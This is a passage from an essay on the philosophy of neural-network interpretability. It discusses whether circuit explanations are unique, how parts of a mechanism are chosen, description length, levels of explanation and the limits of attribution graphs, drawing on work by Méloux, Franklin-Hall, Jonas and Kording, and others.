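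Different divisions at the same level can still be compatible. For example, two sets of axes can both correctly describe the same point in a plane. The descriptions conflict only if each includes the claim that later steps in the network use its particular coordinates.

### How many explanations pass the same tests?

An intervention was enough to reject the rival account above. Realists would have a harder problem if many rivals passed every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes a given set of tests. They call two explanations incompatible if both address the same behaviour and use the same method but propose different algorithms, or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

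Their main example was a network that did the same task as the one above but had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team listed every possible circuit and ran each one on its own, without the remaining neurons and connections. They found 85 circuits that did the task perfectly. They then tried to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in ways that fitted the activations. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such sets of labels, giving 45,543 explanations in total.

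The team also worked in reverse, starting with two algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that could carry out their steps. A match counted only if swapping the neurons' states between inputs always had the effect that the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

When the team widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks where the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Preferring simpler or sparser explanations didn't narrow them to one either.

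Some of this variety comes from the labels. A neuron that computes a + b outputs 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. It is an OR gate if we count everything above 0 as "on", and an AND gate if we count only 2. Later neurons rule out some of these choices, but many remained possible in Méloux and colleagues' networks. It is more natural to say that the neuron counts active inputs, but neither label can express this because a logic gate has only two possible outputs. The totals also count two circuits separately even if they differ by a single connection. So the number of serious disagreements is probably smaller than these totals, though the two algorithms that both passed do seriously disagree.

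The circuit test was also fairly weak because it removed everything outside a circuit at once. The six-subcomponent circuit for "The princess lost" passed a similar test before an adversary broke it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, in which an explanation must account for all of the network's states, with a reason for anything left out. It is unclear whether only one explanation would pass such tests.

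So finding a circuit that reproduces a large network's behaviour doesn't show that no other circuit would, and a claim of uniqueness needs a further argument. The experiments are much weaker evidence of how many explanations a large network has. The wider networks still had only one task to learn, so they probably had more spare capacity. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of a fixed size on several tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as the number of tasks rose from one to four, then didn't change significantly. A language model has an enormous number of tasks, and if it relies on superposition, it has little spare capacity.

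The team tested one larger network, which had two layers of 128 neurons and distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its final layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209 of them. This is weak evidence about scale, because the part they searched was no bigger than the other networks they tested.

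Realists can also accept that some differences between explanations don't matter. Joshi and colleagues treat identifiability as a claim about what structure researchers can recover, not about which entities exist. The evidence narrows the explanations to an equivalence class, a set that researchers can't tell apart with the available experiments. Some methods, for instance, can recover a set of concepts but not their order or scale, and two lists that differ only in order aren't rival theories. The ambiguity is more serious if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, because the method then can't separate them. A realist could claim only that the structure shared by the whole class is real. That works well for reordered lists, but in Méloux and colleagues' example the class contains different algorithms, which may share little more than the behaviour they were meant to explain.

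### Quarter-neurons

Philosophers of biology face a version of this problem. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, argues that mechanists have no account of the right way to divide a system. Her example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter when other neurotransmitter reaches it. The textbook explanation mentions receptors, channels and ions. One could instead cut the cell into four chunks along its length. The incoming neurotransmitter changes the state of the first chunk, each chunk changes the next, and the last one releases neurotransmitter. This account is true, and its parts are organised and causally related, but it is a terrible explanation.

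Franklin-Hall shows that quarter-neurons pass the tests that mechanists have offered. Several kinds of instrument can detect their properties. Changing one changes the cell's output, and stimulating the cell changes each of them, so they pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability. Requiring parts to have stable properties does little to exclude quarter-neurons, because they have some stable properties. Requiring the most stable parts would lead to atoms and physical laws, which mechanists don't want in an explanation of a nerve cell. Mechanists could also accept only the parts that scientists use, but this would describe scientific practice without explaining what makes it good.

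We could divide Llama's 32 layers into four blocks of eight. Researchers can detect each block's activity in several ways, and replacing its output would change the model's predictions. So a part can pass tests of whether it is real and still belong to a useless decomposition.

This is also a problem for pluralists, because quarter-neurons support some predictions and interventions. Pluralists could reply that the textbook account supports more, such as the prediction that blocking sodium channels with a drug will stop the signal. But an account in terms of atoms would in principle support more still. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, raises a related objection to the interventionist account of causal explanation. Without effective limits on which variables an explanation may use, she argues, the account either gives no reason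 to prefer high-level explanations to low-level ones or favors explanations so high-level that they are nearly empty.

Even with a list of good parts, we would have to decide which of them belong to the same mechanism. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, argues that convention always plays some role in deciding where one mechanism ends and another begins. For example, if a language model used the same attention head to close brackets and quotation marks, we could describe one mechanism for closing both or two mechanisms that share a part, and we couldn't choose between these descriptions by experimenting on the head.

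Realists can reply that choosing a question doesn't determine its answer. If we ask why a model predicts an angle bracket instead of a round one, we still have to discover which subcomponents matter. Kaiser argues that we pick out the components of a mechanism by their role in one behaviour, but the parts of an organism by their role in all its characteristic behaviours. A realist could therefore look for a single decomposition of the whole network, with the circuit for each behaviour made up of parts from it. Researchers would still have to choose texts to represent the network's characteristic behaviour, and a different choice could favour different parts.

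*Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) replies directly to the quarter-neuron example. It proposes that a part is good because of its place in a wider set of robust explanatory relations. On one way of applying this idea, sodium channels are good parts because they also help to explain the heartbeat and the effects of local anaesthetics, whereas the second quarter of a nerve cell explains little beyond Franklin-Hall's example. Llama's addition neurons also do well by this standard, since they help to explain both sums and questions about months. But a block of eight layers takes part in everything the model does, so a good part can't simply be one that appears in many explanations.

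The blocks are uninformative because all four matter on every input, so they can't explain how closing a bracket differs from naming a state's capital. VPD's requirement that as few components as possible matter on any one input counts against such a division, and nothing on the mechanists' list does. But the requirement amounts to a preference for short descriptions, so the realist needs to explain why the shortest description should be the correct one.

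### Could the shortest description decide?

Under the minimum description length principle, the best description is the one that takes the fewest bits in total. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that description length may be a better target than sparsity. A dictionary with a separate latent for every activation vector would be as sparse as possible, with one latent active at a time, but it would be as long as the data. It would score poorly on description length, which also counts the bits needed to list the parts.

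However, the length of a description depends on the language. Take two algorithms for detecting whether a and b differ. One checks that at least one is on and that they aren't both on. The other checks for "a without b" or "b without a". The table shows how many operations each one takes in two languages, where "but not" is a single operation that outputs 1 if its first input is on and its second is off:

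| Algorithm | AND, OR, NOT | OR, "but not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least one, but not both | 4 | 4 |
| One without the other | 5 | 3 |

The algorithm with the shorter description is different in each language. For general-purpose languages, this effect is limited. A fixed set of rules can translate any description in one language into the other, so a decomposition's shortest descriptions in the two languages can't differ in length by more than the length of the rules. If the rules take 10,000 bits and one decomposition's shortest description is a million bits shorter than its rival's, it will be shorter in both languages, but the order can change when the lengths are close.

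Description length can help to choose between faithful decompositions, but it can't replace the test of faithfulness. This holds even if, as a realist might insist, we describe the network using only its own operations, weighted sums and ReLUs. In the small network, the rival account is wrong but slightly shorter to write, because its ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a) have no constant, while the actual neurons do. We can reject it only by also requiring the description to match what happens inside the network.

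Researchers must also decide what to describe. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, sparse dictionaries give short descriptions of activations, and VPD gives short descriptions of the weights that matter on each input. They ultimately want a short description of the computation and regard the weights as only a proxy for it.

Their method for grouping subcomponents into larger components does use description length, but it has a setting, α, that weighs the number of components against their complexity, and they didn't tune it carefully. A simplified example shows how much can depend on such a setting. Suppose one subcomponent matters at 100 positions in a text, and another matters at 80 of those same positions. Each time a component matters, naming it costs 13 bits, plus α bits for every subcomponent it contains. The total costs are:

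separate: 180 × (13 + α) = 2,340 + 180α

merged: 100 × (13 + 2α) = 1,300 + 200α

The two subcomponents are merged if α is below 52, so they form one part when α is 50 and two parts when it is 55. This disagreement is fairly harmless, because the merged component contains both subcomponents and the two descriptions can be true at different levels. However, the algorithms "at least one, but not both" and "one without the other" have different intermediate steps, and only an experiment on the network can show which steps it takes.

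## At what level does the explanation end?

If accounts at several levels can all be true of a network, researchers have to decide how far down to go. Machamer and colleagues say that an explanation "bottoms out" in the entities and activities that a field accepts as basic for its purposes. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions that bend, bond, attract and diffuse. They rarely go down to quantum physics, because few of their problems require it. A scientist who studies animal behavior may stop much higher. Stopping points also change over time. Seventeenth-century mechanical explanations relied on shapes and motions such as pushing and turning. Later scientists added chemical and electrical activities because they needed them to explain more.

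### Does a lower level always explain more?

Some philosophers think a field should explain things at the lowest level it can. *Reducing mind to molecular pathways* (2006) defends a "ruthless reductionism", on which molecular neuroscience can explain thought and behaviour directly. Experiments may not settle the matter. Bickle (2021), in *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, notes that mechanists and ruthless reductionists both claim to account for the same work on CREB, a protein linked to lasting memories. Adele Abrahamsen and a co-author argue that finding the genes and proteins behind memory or the body clock is a real gain, but that explaining the behaviour scientists started with also requires knowing how the system is organised at higher levels.

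Franklin-Hall thinks mechanists have a "stop problem". Mechanists believe that describing the parts inside a black box improves an explanation, so describing the parts of those parts should improve it further. If mechanists point out that scientists stop early, a reductionist can reply that human minds are too weak to take in the full explanation at once.

Neural networks are an unusual test case for this dispute because interpretability researchers start with every weight and every operation, whereas a biologist who goes down a level usually has to discover what is there. Interpretability researchers lack an account of the levels between those details and the network's behavior.

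### One emoticon at five levels

Suppose a language model reads "thanks :" and predicts a closing bracket, which completes a smiley. An explanation of this prediction could stop at any of five levels.

The highest level is the learned feature. The model has a feature for the start of an emoticon, and this feature raises the bracket's score when active. An account like this was enough for Bushnaq and colleagues to edit their emoticon subcomponent, because they did not need to know how its reading had come about. But with this account, we can predict when the feature will be active only from its label, which may be wrong.

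One step down are the neurons and their nonlinear functions. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the feature's strength is 2(N₁ − N₂), where

N₁ = ReLU(colon + chat − 1) and N₂ = ReLU(colon + number − 1).

Here "colon" is 1 if the text ends in a colon, "chat" is 1 if the text is informal, and "number" is 1 if a number comes just before the colon. Otherwise each is 0.

| Text | N₁ | N₂ | Strength of the feature |
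| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| thanks : | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| see you at 7: | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I just turned 30 : | 1 | 1 | 0 |

From the label, we would expect the feature to be active in the third text, where a smile is likely. From the neurons, we can predict that it won't be, because the model treats the colon as part of a time. Explaining the feature through neurons also makes the account longer and less tidy, since a real feature can depend on very many neurons, and N₂ probably helps with clock times too.

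The individual weights are the level below the neurons. The full set of weights includes every small influence that the account of N₁ and N₂ left out, and together with the nonlinear functions it determines the output for any text. But suppose the emoticon subcomponent contributes 0.6 to one weight and the other subcomponents contribute −0.5, so that the weight is 0.1. A reader could not tell from this value that the weight has anything to do with emoticons, and the connection would look weak.

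An explanation could go down to the individual arithmetic operations, in which the computer multiplies N₁ by 0.1, adds the result to a running total and does the same for millions of other weights. It would then include the order of the steps, which matters because computers round. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, and 1 if it subtracts first. When two tokens are almost tied, rounding differences could decide which one the model predicts. But an ordinary network carries out the same sequence of multiplications and additions for any text of the same length, so the list of operations alone can't explain why "thanks :" leads to a smile and "see you at 7:" doesn't.

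The last level is the hardware. Describing the transistors would help explain the model's speed, power consumption and occasional faults. However, the same weights would produce the bracket on a very different chip, so most details of the hardware make no difference to the prediction.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi place both a network's matrix multiplications and its hardware at the "implementation level". The term comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished what a system computes and why from the algorithm and representations it uses, and from the physical device that runs the algorithm. In their view, researchers still lack an account of a network's algorithms.

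The five stops don't form a simple series of parts within parts. For example, the computer uses a weight in multiplications, but the weight isn't made of them. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024), in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science*, warn against confusing levels of mechanisms with other kinds of level, such as size or complexity.

Anyone with the weights can answer a question such as "What if the number were 31?" by running the model again, but each run answers only one such question. With the account of N₂, we can answer it for every number at once and identify which texts to worry about. A reductionist could still say that the full explanation is at the lowest level and that we need the account of N₂ only because we are too limited to grasp that explanation. But the account seems to be more than a convenience, because it describes a fact about the network, which is that all these texts have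 the same effect on N₂.

### Influence graphs and computational graphs

An attribution graph connects features or subcomponents directly, leaving out the neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that such graphs, including their own, are not full explanations. A computational graph specifies what function each node computes, so we could use it to work out the output for any text. An attribution graph shows only how strongly the nodes influenced one another on a particular input, so we can't calculate the output from it without going back to the original model.

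Suppose one network computes a + b and another computes ReLU(a + b − 1), and both inputs are 1. If we measure influence by multiplying each input by its gradient, both networks have the same graph, with one arrow of strength 1 from a and another from b. But if we set a to 0, the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The arrows don't show that the second network needs both inputs.

Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of how strong an influence is. Suppose an attention head gives one token a score of 10 and another a score of 0, so that the first receives 99.995% of the attention. A slight change in the higher score has almost no effect, so the gradient method estimates that lowering it to 0 would reduce the first token's share by about 0.05 percentage points. The share would actually fall to 50%.

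To turn an attribution graph into a computational one, researchers would have to describe how the subcomponents combine at each neuron's nonlinear function. Bushnaq and colleagues' first results suggest that these interactions may be simpler than they could have been. They speculate that if many subcomponents interacted, removing many of them without affecting the output would be hard. If they are right, a full computational graph might be manageable, but they call the evidence far from definitive.

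### Stopping at an unexplained feature

An explanation that leaves out how a feature is produced seems to have the kind of gap that Machamer and colleagues exclude from a complete description of a mechanism. Whether the gap matters depends on the question the explanation is meant to answer.

To explain what the emoticon subcomponent does to the output, we can stop at the feature. The feature has a strength of 2 when N₁ and N₂ are 1 and 0, and also when they are 2 and 1, so the subcomponent writes the same thing in both cases. The difference in neuron values may still matter elsewhere, because other subcomponents read the same neurons. We also need to look at the neurons to explain when the model will miss an emoticon, because that depends on N₂.

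Researchers can test whether a feature is a good place to end an explanation by producing the feature in a different way. Feucht and colleagues did this by patching from sums into questions about months, and showed that later steps needed the total, not how the model had reached it.

This defence relies on ignoring details that make no difference, and Franklin-Hall doubts that this principle can select the right level in general. The case also differs from biology, where a neurobiologist who stops at a sodium channel can leave the rest to chemists, who have a good account of charges and bonds. Nobody yet has an account of how a language model produces most of its features. Stopping at features is reasonable for some purposes, but how the network produces them is still a question for interpretability researchers.

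### A chip with nothing hidden

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understood. The chip, the MOS 6502, has 3,510 transistors and powered the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Jonas and Kording's simulation gave them the state of every transistor while the chip started one of three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall).

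Jonas and Kording removed the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, removing any one of 1,565 had no effect, and removing any one of the other 385 stopped only one or two. The transistors perform simple functions, such as helping to add numbers, that one game needed and another didn't. Jonas and Kording therefore knew it would be wrong to call a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" because removing it stopped only Donkey Kong.

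Other methods had similar problems. Some transistors switched on more often at particular levels of screen brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Some of these closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. The clock and the read-write state are real variables in the chip, but finding them did little to explain how it processes information.

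An engineer would explain that a computer chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, adds two stored numbers and saves the result. The adder consists of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors. Most of this explanation doesn't involve individual transistors.

Jonas and Kording partly accept the objection that their experiments were crude. They say removing transistors could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can choose much narrower tasks than a video game, and they can swap activations between matched inputs instead of only removing parts.

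The comparison is also weak on localization. Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall because of the program that the chip reads from memory, so there was no reason to expect a transistor specific to either game. A language model's weights contain what it has learned about emoticons, so a part for emoticons is much more plausible. Still, the study is good evidence that complete access to a system and the ability to remove any part of it are not enough to understand it. The engineers' account also depends on a hierarchy that people designed, and a trained network may not have one as clear.

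### Does understanding require compression?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, propose that we are missing a compact description of these networks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go, and any short list would leave out many that matter. Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from anything simpler. Adults know, for example, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

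They also doubt that a network has anything like a temperature, which is a good summary of a gas because the gas's atoms are interchangeable. But the transistors in a chip aren't interchangeable in their roles either, and engineers can still describe the chip briefly.

Their argument is also mainly about the whole network, while most explanations concern one behaviour. The circuit that closes quotation marks in Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse network had only 12 nodes. An explanation doesn't have to include every fact the network uses, either. We can understand how a phone book works without knowing the numbers in it. Similarly, a model's procedure for getting from a city to its state and then to the capital might be simple even though the list of capitals is long.

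Some evidence suggests that training can produce compact procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time and then suddenly does well on new ones. Estimates of the network's complexity, such as its minimum description length, typically fall during this change. The best-known cases involve small networks and simple tasks, so they don't show how much of a large language model can be compressed.

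Lillicrap and Kording accept that someone may eventually find a compact description of trained networks. They say a useful one would let people write a powerful network directly, without training it. Olah's team met this standard on a small scale by setting the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, but nobody has come close to doing so for a whole language model.

### Explaining training instead

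Lillicrap and Kording suggest concentrating on how networks learn, because the code that defines and trains an image classifier can be under 100 lines long. They recommend that neuroscientists likewise ask how the brain "learns to work" instead of how it works.

Why a mechanism exists and how it works are different questions. Natural selection explains why animals have hearts, but a surgeon needs to know how a heart pumps. Similarly, an account of training might explain that a model has an emoticon feature because emoticons were common in the training text and predicting them reduced the loss, but we could not use that account to identify which subcomponent to edit. The same training code can also produce different weights if the random seed changes. If we add the seed and all the training data, the account determines the weights almost exactly, but it is no longer short.

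*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the full training history. It treats what it would mean to understand even these networks as an open question.

The two kinds of account can still support each other. If few messages in the training text had an emoticon after a number, N₂ would have increased the training loss very little, which would help explain why the model still fails to complete the emoticon after "I just turned 30 :". But we couldn't have inferred N₂ from the training text alone, because training might equally have produced a network that handles such messages correctly.
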